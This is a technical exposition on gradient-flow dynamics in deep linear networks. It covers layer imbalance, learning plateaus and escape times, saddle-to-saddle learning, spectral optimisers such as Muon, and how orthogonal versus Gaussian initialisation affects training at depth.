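| Model | Starting weights | Time to reach u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| Chain, c = 0 | 0.032 and 0.032 | 3.45 |
| Chain, c = 0.1 | 0.003 and 0.316 | 1.81 |
| Chain, c = 1 | 0.001 and 1 | 0.60 |
| Chain, c = 10 | 0.0003 and 3.16 | 0.07 |

The chain with c = 10 is ten times as fast as regression only under gradient flow, which has no step size. In gradient descent, the curvature of the loss limits the step. At the solution, the chain's curvature is sqrt(c² + 4s²), about 10.2, compared with 1 for regression, so its largest stable step is about ten times smaller, which cancels the gain.

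An imbalance also lets the product change sign. Suppose a chain with both weights equal to 1 has learned the target 1, and the target then changes to −1. The balanced chain moves back along the line a_1 = a_2 and stalls at the origin, whereas an unbalanced chain passes through u = 0 at speed |c|. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) proves a matrix version of this result. In its simulations, the balanced network escaped only after a very long delay, because of numerical errors.

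Dominé and colleagues solve gradient flow exactly for L = 2, assuming whitened data, a hidden layer as wide as the smaller of the input and output, and an imbalance W_2^T W_2 − W_1 W_1^T equal to c times the identity matrix. If the starting weights line up with the data, every mode follows the scalar equation above. As c approaches zero, each mode's learning curve becomes a sigmoid, with a plateau followed by a rapid rise. As |c| grows, the curve approaches 1 − e^{−|c|t}, with the same rate for every mode. For example, when c = 10, the factor multiplying (s − u) stays between 10 and 11.7 for modes of strength 3 and 1.

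Theorists call learning "lazy" when the network's internal representations barely change during training, and "rich" when they adapt to the task. Dominé and colleagues show that the relative size of the layers, as well as the overall size of the weights, can move a network from one regime to the other. Their assumption about the imbalance is roughly true of some initialisations used in practice. In very wide networks, LeCun initialisation, which draws random weights with a variance of one over the number of inputs to the layer, gives an imbalance close to a multiple of the identity.

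In deeper chains, all the layers except one must be large for the chain to learn as fast as regression. For example, consider three chains with L = 3 and the same product, u = 0.001. In each, u moves at rate K (s − u), and K also sets how fast the loss falls. When all the weights are 0.1, K is 0.0003. When only one weight is large, as with 1, 0.032 and 0.032, K is still only 0.002. When the weights are 1, 0.001 and 1, K is about 1, and the chain learns as fast as regression.

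For matrices, Wendin and Altafini give a similar condition that guarantees the loss falls exponentially. One layer must be the smallest, and the layers must grow from it towards both ends of the network. The conserved matrices must show this growth in enough directions, and the widths must not narrow and then widen again. Since the conserved matrices stay constant, the larger layers can never shrink below a fixed size, so the product of all layers but the smallest stays away from zero. The eigenvalues of the conserved matrices give a lower bound on how fast the loss falls. This bound is zero if some hidden layer is narrower than both its neighbours, but training may still be fast in that case.

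It also matters which layer is the large one. Consider a network with many inputs, one hidden unit and one output, so that W = a w for a number a and a row vector w. Its end-to-end map moves according to

dW/dt = −a² G − ‖w‖² × the projection of G onto W.

If a = 10 and w is tiny, every component of the error shrinks about 100 times as fast as in regression. If w has length 10 and a is tiny, the component along w shrinks quickly, but the others shrink only a² times as fast as in regression. For a target of length 1, a settles near 0.1 or below, so W turns towards the target at most about a hundredth as fast as it would in regression.

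Dominé and colleagues find the same asymmetry in networks with more inputs than outputs and a hidden layer as wide as the output. If the second layer has much larger weights, learning is exponential throughout. If the first layer does, the network first fits what it can with the directions it already has, then rotates them after a delay that depends on the size of the imbalance. Wendin and Altafini's condition excludes this second case, because at L = 2 it allows the first layer to have the larger weights only if the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input.

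### Finite steps and weight decay

The conservation law is exact only for gradient flow on the plain loss. With a finite step size η, one step changes the imbalance by

η² × (g_{j+1}^T g_{j+1} − g_j g_j^T),

where g_j is the gradient of layer j. The terms proportional to η cancel, for the same reason as in gradient flow. In the chain with L = 2, each step multiplies the imbalance c by 1 − η²(s − u)², so for ordinary step sizes it slowly shrinks. With η = 0.1, s = 1 and u near zero, it loses 1% per step. For matrices, the change can go either way, and a balanced network can drift out of balance.

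Nguegnang and colleagues prove that the drift stays bounded if the steps are small enough. Each step changes the imbalance by an amount proportional to η² times the squared gradient, and lowers the loss by at least a fixed fraction of η times the squared gradient. The loss cannot fall by more than its starting value, so the total drift is at most proportional to the starting loss times the largest step size. This bound is important because a bounded product does not by itself keep the layers bounded, since one layer can grow without limit while another shrinks. If the imbalance never exceeds δ, Nguegnang and colleagues show that

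‖W_j‖² ≤ ‖W‖^{2/L} + (L + 1)² δ

for every layer, where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. They use this to prove that gradient descent converges to a critical point, with a permitted step size that does not shrink exponentially with depth.

Weight decay, the penalty on the size of the weights, breaks the law more systematically. A penalty of μ/2 times the sum of all squared weights adds −μW_j to the velocity of each layer. With this term, the derivation by Arora and colleagues implies that the imbalance decays as e^{−2μt} instead of staying constant, whatever the data and the loss. With μ = 0.0001 and a step size of 0.1, the imbalance halves about every 35,000 steps.

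The penalty has this effect because it is smallest on balanced weights. Lindsey and Menon prove, for square layers and a map W of full rank, that among all the ways to factor W, the balanced ones, and no others, minimize the sum of squared weights. They also show that the imbalance shrinks as e^{−2t} along a flow that lowers the penalty while holding W fixed.

In the chain with L = 2, the penalty is proportional to a_1² + a_2² = sqrt(c² + 4u²), which also multiplies (s − u) in the equation for the product. Weight decay therefore removes the imbalance that shortens the plateau. This takes a time of order 1/μ, and when μ is small, a chain that starts with c = 1 learns its target long before then.

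## The slow start near zero

Linear regression makes its fastest progress at the start of training, when the error is largest. A deep linear network that starts from small weights learns slowly at first, because each layer's gradient contains the product of all the other layers, which is close to zero. Its loss curve begins with a long plateau and then drops suddenly.

The mode equation from the previous section describes both phases. Saxe and colleagues derived it for a mode that has the same weight a in every layer. Under gradient flow, each weight moves at the speed

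da/dt = a^{L−1} (s − u).

Since the mode's strength is u = a^L, this gives

du/dt = L u^{2−2/L} (s − u).

For L ≥ 2, the factor L u^{2−2/L} holds the mode back while u is small.

### Depth two

At L = 2 the equation becomes du/dt = 2u(s − u). This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a limit. Separating the variables and integrating gives the time the mode takes to grow from a starting strength u_0 to u:

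t = (1/2s) ln[ u (s − u_0) / (u_0 (s − u)) ].

Solving for u gives

u(t) = s e^{2st} / (e^{2st} − 1 + s/u_0).

This curve is a sigmoid, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. If s = 1 and both weights start at 0.01, the mode takes 3.5 units of time to reach a tenth of its target and another 2.2 to reach nine tenths. If the weights start a hundred times smaller, the first phase takes 8.1 units, but the rise from a tenth to nine tenths still takes 2.2.

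Linear regression has no slow first phase. A mode that starts near zero gets halfway to its target s in a time of about 0.69, whatever the size of s. In the two-layer network, this time is proportional to 1/s, up to a logarithmic factor, so the network learns strong modes sooner than weak ones.

Saxe and colleagues also trained a network with tanh activations on their task of 32 orthogonal input patterns, and its modes followed similar sigmoid curves. They expect the resemblance to depend on the problem.

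### The escape time at greater depth

While u is much smaller than s, the error stays close to s, and the equation for each weight simplifies to

da/dt ≈ s a^{L−1}.

Integrating from a starting weight ε to a small fixed threshold ϑ gives the escape time:

- L = 1: (ϑ − ε) / s
- L = 2: ln(ϑ/ε) / s
- L ≥ 3: (ε^{−(L−2)} − ϑ^{−(L−2)}) / ((L − 2) s)

The escape time for regression approaches a constant as ε shrinks. At depth L = 2 it grows like log(1/ε), and at greater depth it grows like ε^{−(L−2)}. The next table gives exact solutions of the scalar chain with s = 1, where every weight starts at ε and training runs until the product reaches 0.5.

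| Depth L | Time from ε = 0.1 | Time from ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| 3 | 9.14 | 99.1 |
| 4 | 49.7 | 5,000 |

With a step size of 0.1, the chain with L = 4 and ε = 0.01 needs about 50,000 steps, compared with 7 for regression. Making the starting weights ten times smaller adds 2.3 to the time at L = 2, but it multiplies the time by about 11 at L = 3 and by 100 at L = 4.

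Greater depth also makes the end of the plateau more abrupt. At L = 2, small weights grow exponentially. At L = 3, the simplified equation has the solution a(t) = 1/(1/ε − st), which grows faster than any exponential. For s = 1 and ε = 0.01, each weight is 0.02 at time 50. At time 90 it is 0.1, and the loss has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.499, which gives little reason to expect a sharp drop. The product then reaches a tenth of its target at about time 98 and nine tenths at about time 100.

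The same scaling holds for random weight matrices. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, 2021) multiplied random starting weights by a factor α and let α shrink to zero. The time to leave the neighbourhood of the origin was of order log(1/α) for L = 2 and α^{−(L−2)} for L > 2. Their analysis covers general convex losses, provided the zero map is not already optimal. Watanabe and colleagues prove the same scaling for networks with one output and small random weights.

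### Small weights or a small product

Saxe and colleagues found that an infinitely deep network is slower than a shallow one by only a finite amount, which seems to contradict these escape times. The results differ because Jacot and colleagues keep the size of each layer's weights the same as depth increases, so every added layer makes the starting product smaller, while Saxe and colleagues keep the starting product u_0 the same, so deeper networks need larger individual weights.

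In the scalar chain with s = 1, a starting product of 0.001 requires weights of 0.032 at L = 2 but 0.93 at L = 100. The table gives the time to reach a product of 0.5 under both conventions. The last column converts the fixed-product times into step counts, using a step size of 0.1/L. The step size must shrink as L grows because the curvature of the loss at the solution is L when s = 1.

| Depth L | Time if every weight starts at 0.1 | Time if the product starts at 0.001 | Steps of size 0.1/L if the product starts at 0.001 |
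|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 7 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 69 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 270 |
| 4 | 50 | 16 | 620 |
| 10 | 12 million | 32 | 3,200 |
| 100 | about 10^96 | 8.9 | 8,900 |

With a fixed product, the time under gradient flow eventually falls with depth, and Saxe and colleagues show that it tends to zero. The number of steps instead rises towards a limit of about 10,000 here. Saxe and colleagues also saw the number of steps level off in networks trained on handwritten digits.

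The limit is finite but still about 145 times the number of steps at L = 2. The extra delay is proportional to s/u_0, so very deep networks learn quickly only if their modes start close to their target strength. If the product starts at 0.5 × 10^{−6} instead, the delay is 2,000 times as long. Adding layers while keeping each one small makes u_0 shrink exponentially with depth, so there is no finite limit.

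### One mode after another

A network with several inputs and outputs usually has several modes to learn. Suppose the target has singular values 3, 2, 1 and 0.1, the data are whitened, and each mode starts with a weight of 0.01 in every layer, aligned with the data. Regression starts from zero. The modes then evolve independently, and each reaches half its target strength at the following time.

| Singular value s | Regression | L = 2 | L = 3 |
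|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 1.7 | 33 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 35 | 980 |

Regression learns all four modes at the same rate. The networks learn them in order of strength, and the weakest mode accounts for most of the training time. That mode contributes 0.005 to a starting loss of about 7, less than 0.1%, yet 87% of the training time at L = 2 and 90% at L = 3 comes after the other three modes are half learned. Whitening the inputs removes the slow directions of linear regression, but a deep linear network still has slow directions if the target's singular values are spread out. If a small remaining error is acceptable, training can stop long before the network learns the weakest modes.

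When the modes appear far enough apart in time, the loss curve is a staircase. In this example, the plateaus are clear at L = 3 because each of the first three modes rises quickly compared with the wait for the next one. At L = 2, the rises of the two strongest modes overlap, and only smaller starting weights would separate them.

On each plateau the weights are near one of the saddles described earlier, first the origin and then one whose map contains only the strongest mode. Jacot and colleagues call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. They proved the first stage, assuming that the regression gradient at the zero map has a unique largest singular value. As the starting weights shrink to zero, the path out of the origin approaches that of a network with one unit in each hidden layer, apart from a rotation of the hidden units. That path leads to a critical point whose map has rank one.

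This happens with probability 1 for L = 2 and L = 3, but for deeper networks Jacot and colleagues proved only that the probability is at least one half. Gradient flow might get stuck at the origin, which is a non-strict saddle. For example, if all three weights start at −0.01 in the scalar chain with L = 3 and s = 1, they rise towards zero ever more slowly. At time 10,000 they are still at about −0.0001, and they never become positive. Jacot and colleagues conjecture that random matrices escape with probability 1 at every depth.

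The later stages are also a conjecture in their paper, for two reasons. Gradient flow might approach the next saddle from a direction that does not lead out again, whereas the random starting weights make this unlikely at the origin. The surface around a rank-one saddle is also harder to analyse for L ≥ 3, because it curves upwards in some directions and is flat in others. Their experiments support the conjecture. A network with L = 4 and hidden layers of width 100, trained to fill in the missing entries of a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3, went through three plateaus, one for each saddle before the solution.

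*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves the whole sequence for L = 2, using the exact solution of gradient flow. If the initial weights have scale ρ, each plateau lasts for a time of order log(1/ρ), while the duration of the jump that ends it does not grow as ρ shrinks. The plateaus last only logarithmically long because the intermediate saddles are all strict.

The map can change a lot during the first plateau even though the loss does not. A classifier picks the class with the largest output, so its accuracy depends on the proportions of the map, not its size. In a wide network with L = 2 and small random weights, gradient flow at first adds every mode in proportion to its singular value. Two modes with singular values 3 and 1 are therefore added in a ratio of 3 to 1, as in the least-squares map. The stronger mode then grows much faster, and by time 1 the ratio is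 about 56 to 1.

A map that consists almost entirely of its strongest mode often classifies worse than the full map. Gusev and colleagues use this to explain why accuracy in their deeper linear networks rose early, dropped and recovered much later. For L = 2, they prove that accuracy both rises and drops while the loss changes by a vanishingly small amount. On one artificial task, accuracy goes from nearly 100% to zero and back to 100%.

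### Small layers in nonlinear networks

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* extends the escape times to networks with a single output and smooth activation functions, such as tanh. These functions are almost linear near zero, so a network with small weights behaves almost like a deep linear network. The layers no longer stay exactly balanced, because exact balance requires the activation to be linear or, more generally, its output to scale in proportion to its input. The paper derives a formula for the drift in balance and proves that the drift stays negligible until the network has left the origin.

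The analysis separates the total depth from the number of small layers. Suppose that the first r layers start at scale ε and the others at scale 1. The time to escape is then proportional to

- 1/Γ for r = 1,
- log(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2,
- ε^{−(r−2)}/Γ for r ≥ 3.

Here Γ, the length of the average of y x over the data, replaces the singular value s. The total depth L, the width and the activation affect only the constant factor.

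In a scalar chain with L = 5 and s = 1, the escape takes a time of about 330,000 if all five weights start at 0.01. If only three start at 0.01 and the other two start at 1, it takes about 100. With two small weights it takes less than 5, and with one the starting size hardly matters. Added layers therefore slow the escape only to the extent that their weights start small.

The law was tested by measuring escape times in nonlinear networks with r from 1 to 6. For each r, the unknown constant was set from the run with the smallest ε, then used to predict the escape times at the other values of ε. The predictions agreed closely with the measurements across 12 random initialisations.

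The law covers only the first escape and requires Γ to be positive. It would not apply to the target y = x² with inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, because y has no linear correlation with x in that case. The paper also finds that when the target combines several nonlinear features, they all begin to grow together. This differs from the one-by-one learning above because the network has one output. Near the origin it responds only to the average of y x, which is a single vector and so has one singular value. A deep linear network with one output also has just one mode on whitened data.

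### Optimisers that equalise the singular values

Gradient descent is slow near the origin because the gradients there are small. An optimiser that ignores the size of the gradient avoids this problem. Muon, which the language model DeepSeek-V4's developers used, replaces all the non-zero singular values of each layer's gradient matrix with approximately 1 and keeps the singular directions. Theorists usually study a simplified version, spectral gradient descent, which sets these values to exactly 1 and leaves out momentum.

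For a mode that is aligned with the data, the gradient of each weight has size (s − u) a^{L−1}. Spectral gradient descent replaces this size with 1, so in the limit of small steps

da/dt = 1

until the mode reaches its target. A weight that starts at ε arrives after a time of s^{1/L} − ε. Starting from 0.0001 instead of 0.01 delays it by about 0.01, at any depth.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) proves that with Muon at L = 2, all the modes grow at the same rate and each stops when it reaches its singular value. The time to learn a mode is proportional to √s, so the network finishes learning the weakest modes first and the strongest last. For the singular values 3, 2, 1 and 0.1, the modes reach half strength at times 1.2, 0.99, 0.70 and 0.21. These times are in different units from those of gradient flow, but the ratios between them can be compared. The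 slowest mode takes about 6 times as long as the fastest, compared with 20 times for gradient flow. Training also never passes near the low-rank saddles.

Random starting weights first have to line up with each other and with the target. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) estimates how long this takes, using small examples and simulations. The layers align earlier when the starting weights are smaller, but they align with the target more slowly when its singular values are close together.

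Rhee and colleagues also point out that although updates of a fixed size cannot blow up, they do not get smaller near the solution, so the weights oscillate around it unless the step size shrinks during training. Halving the step size at every step is enough for convergence once the weights are aligned and close to the solution. Large steps can also trap the weights near the origin. For example, in the scalar chain with L = 2, weights of −0.01 and 0.01 swap values at every step if the step size is 0.02.

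In practice, Muon does not equalise the singular values exactly. It uses a few Newton–Schulz iterations, which push singular values towards 1 using only matrix multiplications. A fixed number of iterations can enlarge a very small singular value only by a limited factor. Long (2026), in *Finite Spectral Depth Controls Gaussian Entrance Rank*, asks whether this limited enlargement is enough to avoid a saddle. In the cubic version of the iteration that Long analyses, each step enlarges a very small singular value by a factor of at most 1.5, so K steps enlarge it by at most 1.5^K, or about 7.6 for K = 5.

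Long's model is a two-layer network with a quadratic activation, which is equivalent to fitting a matrix of the form W^T W. One row of W starts at scale ε and the others at the smaller scale ε^b, with b > 1. Gradient flow first approaches a rank-one saddle. With K iterations, a second direction grows alongside the first as training leaves the origin exactly when 1.5^K λ_2/λ_1 > b, where λ_1 and λ_2 are the two largest eigenvalues of the matrix that describes the task. If λ_2 is half of λ_1 and b = 1.1, the condition holds when K is at least 2.

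Long then proves, under an additional condition on the task, that with enough iterations training avoids the rank-one saddle and reaches a lower loss. In one example, this takes four iterations. The proof gives no general rule for fewer iterations.

Noise can bring back the order of gradient descent. Most training computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples, so the gradient contains random errors. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, analyse spectral gradient descent with such errors, assuming whitened data and aligned, balanced layers. When the noise is much larger than s − u, the noisy gradient has the correct sign only slightly more than half the time. The average update is then approximately proportional to s − u, so the size of the error matters again. After a rescaling of time, the modes follow

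du/dt = u^{1−1/L} (s − u).

Strong modes again finish first. At L = 2, a mode that starts near zero reaches half strength after a time of about 1.76/√s. The separation between modes is milder than under gradient flow, and at any fixed depth this time no longer grows without limit as the starting weights shrink. The separation increases with depth, and as L tends to infinity the equation approaches that of gradient flow at L = 2. Jacobs and Burkholz also trained vision and language models with Muon and found that smaller batches led to internal representations of lower effective rank, which fits this account.

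Learning the modes in order of strength can help a network generalize. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a network of linear layers to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats. Each format had its own encoder or decoder, and all of them shared a 64 × 64 layer in the middle. The underlying task was the same for every pair of formats, but the training data covered only 14 of the 49 pairs. Stochastic gradient descent found a shared solution of rank about 4, which also worked on the pairs missing from the training data. Spectral gradient descent fitted the training pairs equally well but failed on most of the others, and its shared layer had a much higher effective rank. The noise from the small batches used in these runs did not restore enough of the ordering to help.

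## How random starting weights make depth costly

The long plateaus near zero come from weights that all start small. Practitioners usually choose larger random weights, scaled to keep the average size of the network's output the same at every depth. But in a deep and narrow network, the output and the gradients are still close to zero for almost every draw of the weights.

### The typical product of random weights

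Xavier initialisation gives the entries of a d × d weight matrix a mean of zero and a variance of 1/d. In the scalar chain, d is 1, so each weight has a variance of 1. If the weights are independent, the mean square of their product u is the product of their mean squares, which is 1 at every depth.

The product u is typically much smaller than its root mean square of 1. The logarithm of |u| is the sum of the logarithms of the |a_j|, each of which averages −0.635 for a Gaussian weight of variance 1. So |u| is typically about e^{−0.635L}, which is 0.0017 at L = 10 and 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ at L = 50. Rare draws with enormous products keep the mean square at 1.

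A simpler distribution shows the same effect. Suppose each weight has size 0.5 or 1.32 with equal probability. The squares, 0.25 and 1.75, average to 1, but multiplying by one weight of each size shrinks the product to 0.66 of its previous size.

Each weight's gradient contains the product of the other L − 1 weights, so it is typically tiny as well. At L = 50 and s = 1, that product is typically about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The escape-time law for small weights assumed that every weight starts at the same small size. Here most weights have ordinary size, and their product is small only because there are so many.

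### Exponential time in the scalar chain

Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that these small gradients make the number of steps grow exponentially with depth. The theorem covers any loss that depends only on the product u, rises steadily as u increases from −1/2, and reaches its minimum at some u below −1/2. The squared loss with a target of −1 is one example. The starting weights must be independent, with mean zero, variance 1 and an average absolute value below 1, and they must not cluster too tightly around zero. Gaussian and uniform weights both meet these conditions, with average absolute values of 0.80 and 0.87.

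Under these conditions, the loss almost always stays a fixed distance above its minimum for at least e^{cL} steps, where c is a positive constant that does not depend on L. The probability of an exception shrinks exponentially with L. A larger step size does not help much, because the theorem holds even for step sizes that grow exponentially with L.

The proof has to rule out that the gradient grows quickly once the weights begin to move. Shamir shows that for some constant C, and with high probability, every product of L − 1 weights is at most e^{−2CL} and no single weight is smaller than e^{−CL}. A movement of about e^{−CL} can then at most double any of these products, so the gradient stays near e^{−2CL} throughout that neighbourhood. With a step size of at most e^{CL/2}, gradient descent needs roughly

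e^{−CL} / (e^{CL/2} × e^{−2CL}) = e^{CL/2}

steps to leave it. Until then u is almost zero, far from the target.

The sign of the target makes no difference for Gaussian weights. Flipping the signs of the target and one weight leaves the training run otherwise unchanged, and a Gaussian weight is equally likely to be positive or negative.

The sign does matter if every weight starts close to 1. Shamir's second theorem covers this case, again for losses with their minimum below −1/2. It requires every weight to start within L^{−c} of 1, for some positive c, and their product to start between two positive constants. The gradients are then large at first, but gradient descent still needs exponentially many steps.

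To reach a target of −1, the product must change sign, so one weight must cross zero. At first all the weights fall together, staying close because the differences between their squares barely change. By the time they have fallen to 3/4, the product is only (3/4)^L and the gradients have almost vanished. Progress stays slow until one weight turns negative, after which the others grow again and the chain converges.

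For a chain with exactly equal weights and a target of −1, gradient flow takes these times to bring the weights from 1 down to 1/2:

| Depth L | Time |
|---|---|
| 10 | 32 |
| 20 | 15,000 |
| 30 | 9.6 million |

The product is still positive at that point.

Shamir also proves a nearly matching upper bound for the squared loss with a negative target. If the weights start at bounded, slightly different sizes and their product starts above the target, gradient descent with a small enough step size reaches loss ε within about e^{L} steps, up to logarithmic factors of L in the exponent and a factor of log(1/ε). The sizes have to differ because equal weights approach zero together and never cross it.

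These theorems concern plain gradient descent with one weight per layer. Shamir suggests that random noise in the updates, adaptive step sizes, or wider layers might avoid the exponential time.

### Shamir's experiment with matrices

To test whether the same thing happens with matrices, Shamir trained products of L matrices, each 25 × 25, to match the target −I. The depth L ranged from 2 to 8, with 50 runs at each depth for each of three ways of choosing the starting weights. The step size was 0.001, and each run stopped when the loss fell below 0.1 or after a billion steps.

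| Starting layers | Standard deviation of the random entries at L = 8 | Number of steps as depth grows |
|---|---|---|
| Xavier: random entries only | 0.2 | exponential growth |
| Identity plus larger noise, variance 1/(25L) | 0.07 | no exponential growth |
| Identity plus smaller noise, variance 1/(25L)² | 0.005 | exponential growth |

The larger noise is about the most the layers can have without their product blowing up as depth increases. The averages leave out any runs that reached the limit of a billion steps, so they can understate the growth. With only seven depths, it is also hard to distinguish an exponential from another steep curve.

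According to Shamir, the runs that trained quickly did so because a matrix can move around zero, whereas a single number has to pass through it to change sign. Some barrier remains, because −I has a negative determinant in 25 dimensions and a product of layers near the identity almost always has a positive one. With small steps, the map must therefore become singular on the way to −I, but only one of its 25 singular values has to reach zero.

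Small noise probably fails because it leaves the layers too close to the identity. From an exact identity start, every layer remains a multiple of the identity, so the network behaves like 25 copies of a scalar chain with equal weights. Those weights all shrink towards zero, where the loss is flat.

Shamir also tried other objectives and found that exponential time was not particularly common. A network with one input, two hidden units and one output shows how extra width can help. Its end-to-end map is the dot product of two weight vectors, which changes sign when the vectors rotate past perpendicular. Both vectors can stay long throughout, so neither layer's gradient vanishes at the crossing.

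### Gaussian and orthogonal layers

A Gaussian N × N matrix whose entries have variance 1/N roughly preserves the length of a typical vector, but it stretches some directions and shrinks others, even when N is large. Multiplying many such matrices compounds these differences.

To see how, follow N perpendicular directions through the layers. The first keeps a length of about 1. Only the part of the second that lies perpendicular to the first adds anything new, and only the part of the third that lies perpendicular to both, and so on. On average, the k-th direction keeps a fraction (N − k + 1)/N of its squared length at each layer, so the k-th largest singular value of the product is roughly

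((N − k + 1)/N)^{L/2}.

With N = 100 and L = 50, the middle singular value is of order 10⁻⁸. Since the squared singular values still average 1 over random draws, a few must be large. Saxe and colleagues computed the singular values of 500 random products of 1000 × 1000 matrices at several depths. Most were close to zero, with a long tail of very large ones.

The gradient for layer j is A^T G B^T, where G is the regression gradient and A and B are the products of the layers above and below layer j. If A and B are products of many Gaussian matrices, they amplify G in a few directions and shrink it almost to zero in the rest. The network can then correct errors in only a few directions, even though its output has the right average size.

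Orthogonal starting weights avoid this. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so all its singular values are 1, and any product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. For square layers, A^T G B^T therefore has the same size as G in every layer and at every depth. Such layers are also balanced, so the network initially moves as regression would with a step size L times as large, as it does when every layer is the identity.

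Saxe and colleagues compared three kinds of starting weights on handwritten digits. They trained networks with hidden layers of width 1000 at depths from L = 2 to L = 99, chose the best of twenty learning rates for each, and counted the steps until the training error fell below a fixed threshold. The number of steps grew with depth for independent random weights, scaled to preserve the length of typical gradient signals, but not for random orthogonal matrices. The difference was modest at depths around six and much larger in deeper networks.

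The third method, greedy pretraining, gave learning times indistinguishable from those of orthogonal weights. It trains each layer in turn to reproduce its input before training on the real task. In a linear network, this leaves a product of weight matrices whose singular values are close to 1 and whose directions match the principal components of the inputs, the directions along which the inputs vary most. The modes evolve independently during later training only if these components are also the modes' input directions, which is roughly true of the handwritten digits. In a separate test at L = 4 with hidden layers of width 200, a pretrained network learned faster than one with small random weights, even counting the pretraining time.

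Saxe and colleagues call a network dynamically isometric if its singular values all stay close to 1. They also calculated how small changes to the input pass through a 100-layer nonlinear network with tanh units and orthogonal weights. When they multiplied the weights by a factor well below 1, these changes died out across the layers. At a factor of 1, a substantial share of the singular values remained on the order of 1.

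### How wide Gaussian layers must be

Gaussian layers vary less by chance as they get wider. A layer of width d multiplies a vector's squared length by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/d. The logarithm of the length then falls by about 1/(2d) per layer on average, so after L layers a vector of length 1 typically has length about e^{−L/(2d)}. This formula is less accurate for very narrow layers, so the table uses exact averages of the logarithm.

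| Width d | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0017 | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 10⁻²⁷⁶ |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 4 × 10⁻²³ |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| 1000 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

Whether the signal survives depends on the ratio of depth to width. Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020) proved a corresponding theorem about training in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*. Suppose every layer of a depth-L network, including the input and output, has width at most of order L^{1−γ}, where 0 < γ ≤ 1. If L is large enough, then with probability at least 0.9 the loss stays within 20% of the loss of a network that outputs only zeros, for a number of steps exponential in L^γ. At width 1, γ is 1 and the number of steps is exponential in depth, as in Shamir's result.

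Hu and colleagues adapt Shamir's proof to show that the product of any consecutive layers making up at least a tenth of the network is exponentially small at initialization. Each layer's gradient contains the product of the layers before it and the product of the layers after it. At least one of these products covers close to half of the network, so the gradient is exponentially small too. Hu and colleagues also show that the gradients stay this small until the weights have moved a certain distance, and that gradient descent takes exponentially many steps to move them that far.

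Wide Gaussian layers do train efficiently. Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent with Xavier initialisation reaches the lowest loss in polynomial time if every hidden layer has a width of at least a constant times

L × r × κ³ × d_out,

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the size of the target map. Here r is the rank of the input data, κ is its condition number (ignoring directions in which the inputs do not vary), and d_out is the number of outputs. The theorem needs no further assumptions about the data or the target. Earlier guarantees required whitened data and specially chosen starting weights.

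Du and Hu track the network's outputs on the training examples. Apart from terms of order η², one step multiplies the error in these outputs by I − ηP, where the matrix P is a sum of one term per layer. Each term combines the data with the products of the layers above and below. The preconditioner in the end-to-end equation also uses these products, but its derivation requires balanced layers, which Du and Hu do not assume. They prove that in sufficiently wide networks the products remain well conditioned throughout training, so P behaves like L times the corresponding matrix for linear regression.

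The step size must therefore be about L times smaller than in regression, but each step has about L times the effect, so the network, like regression, needs a number of steps proportional to κ log(1/ε). Depth doesn't change the order of the step count here, though each step takes more computation and the constants may differ.

The required width can be very large. For whitened digit images with rank 784, 10 outputs and L = 10, the expression is 78,400, before the unspecified constant. The condition is sufficient, and Du and Hu leave open whether training needs the factors other than L. The theorem by Hu and colleagues shows that the dependence on L is nearly the best possible. In Shamir's experiment, the width of 25 exceeded the depth in every run, yet the Xavier networks still slowed down sharply. This is compatible with Du and Hu's condition, which also depends on the rank and the number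 of outputs and would require a width of at least 5,000 at L = 8.

### Orthogonal layers need no extra width

With orthogonal starting weights, the required width does not depend on depth. Hu and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges at the same rate as regression if the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input and at least a constant times r̃ κ² d_out, ignoring a logarithmic term and the size of the target map. The stable rank r̃ is the sum of the squared singular values of the data divided by the largest squared singular value, so it is at most r. In the digits example, r̃ κ² d_out is 7,840 at every depth.

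With orthogonal starting weights, the products of consecutive layers start with all their singular values equal. The proof shows that each layer changes by an amount proportional to 1/L throughout training, so the total change across all L layers does not grow with depth. If the layers are wide enough to make this total small, the singular values of every product stay within about 10% of their starting values. Gaussian layers also change little, but their products already vary at the start by an amount that depends on L/d, the ratio of depth to width, so the width has to grow with depth to keep this variation small.

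Hu and colleagues tested both predictions by training networks with widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths from 1 to 700. A random linear map produced the targets for 16 random examples, each with 1,024 inputs and 10 outputs. They compared the losses after 1,258 and 10,000 steps. The width a network needed in order to train grew in proportion to its depth with Gaussian weights, but was about the same at every depth with orthogonal weights.

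All these widths were below the 1,024 that the theorem would require for inputs of this size, so orthogonal networks can train well at much smaller widths than the proof covers. This can fail at width 1, where an orthogonal matrix is just +1 or −1. The product of the weights keeps its size at every depth, but if it has the wrong sign, the weights move towards zero, and with small steps they may never reach the target.

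### Starting every layer at the identity

Starting every layer at the identity matrix, which is orthogonal, is closely related to the design of residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. A linear residual layer computes x + Rx, so with R = 0 it begins as the identity. Training R by gradient descent changes the layer exactly as training the full matrix I + R would, unless a penalty pulls R towards zero.

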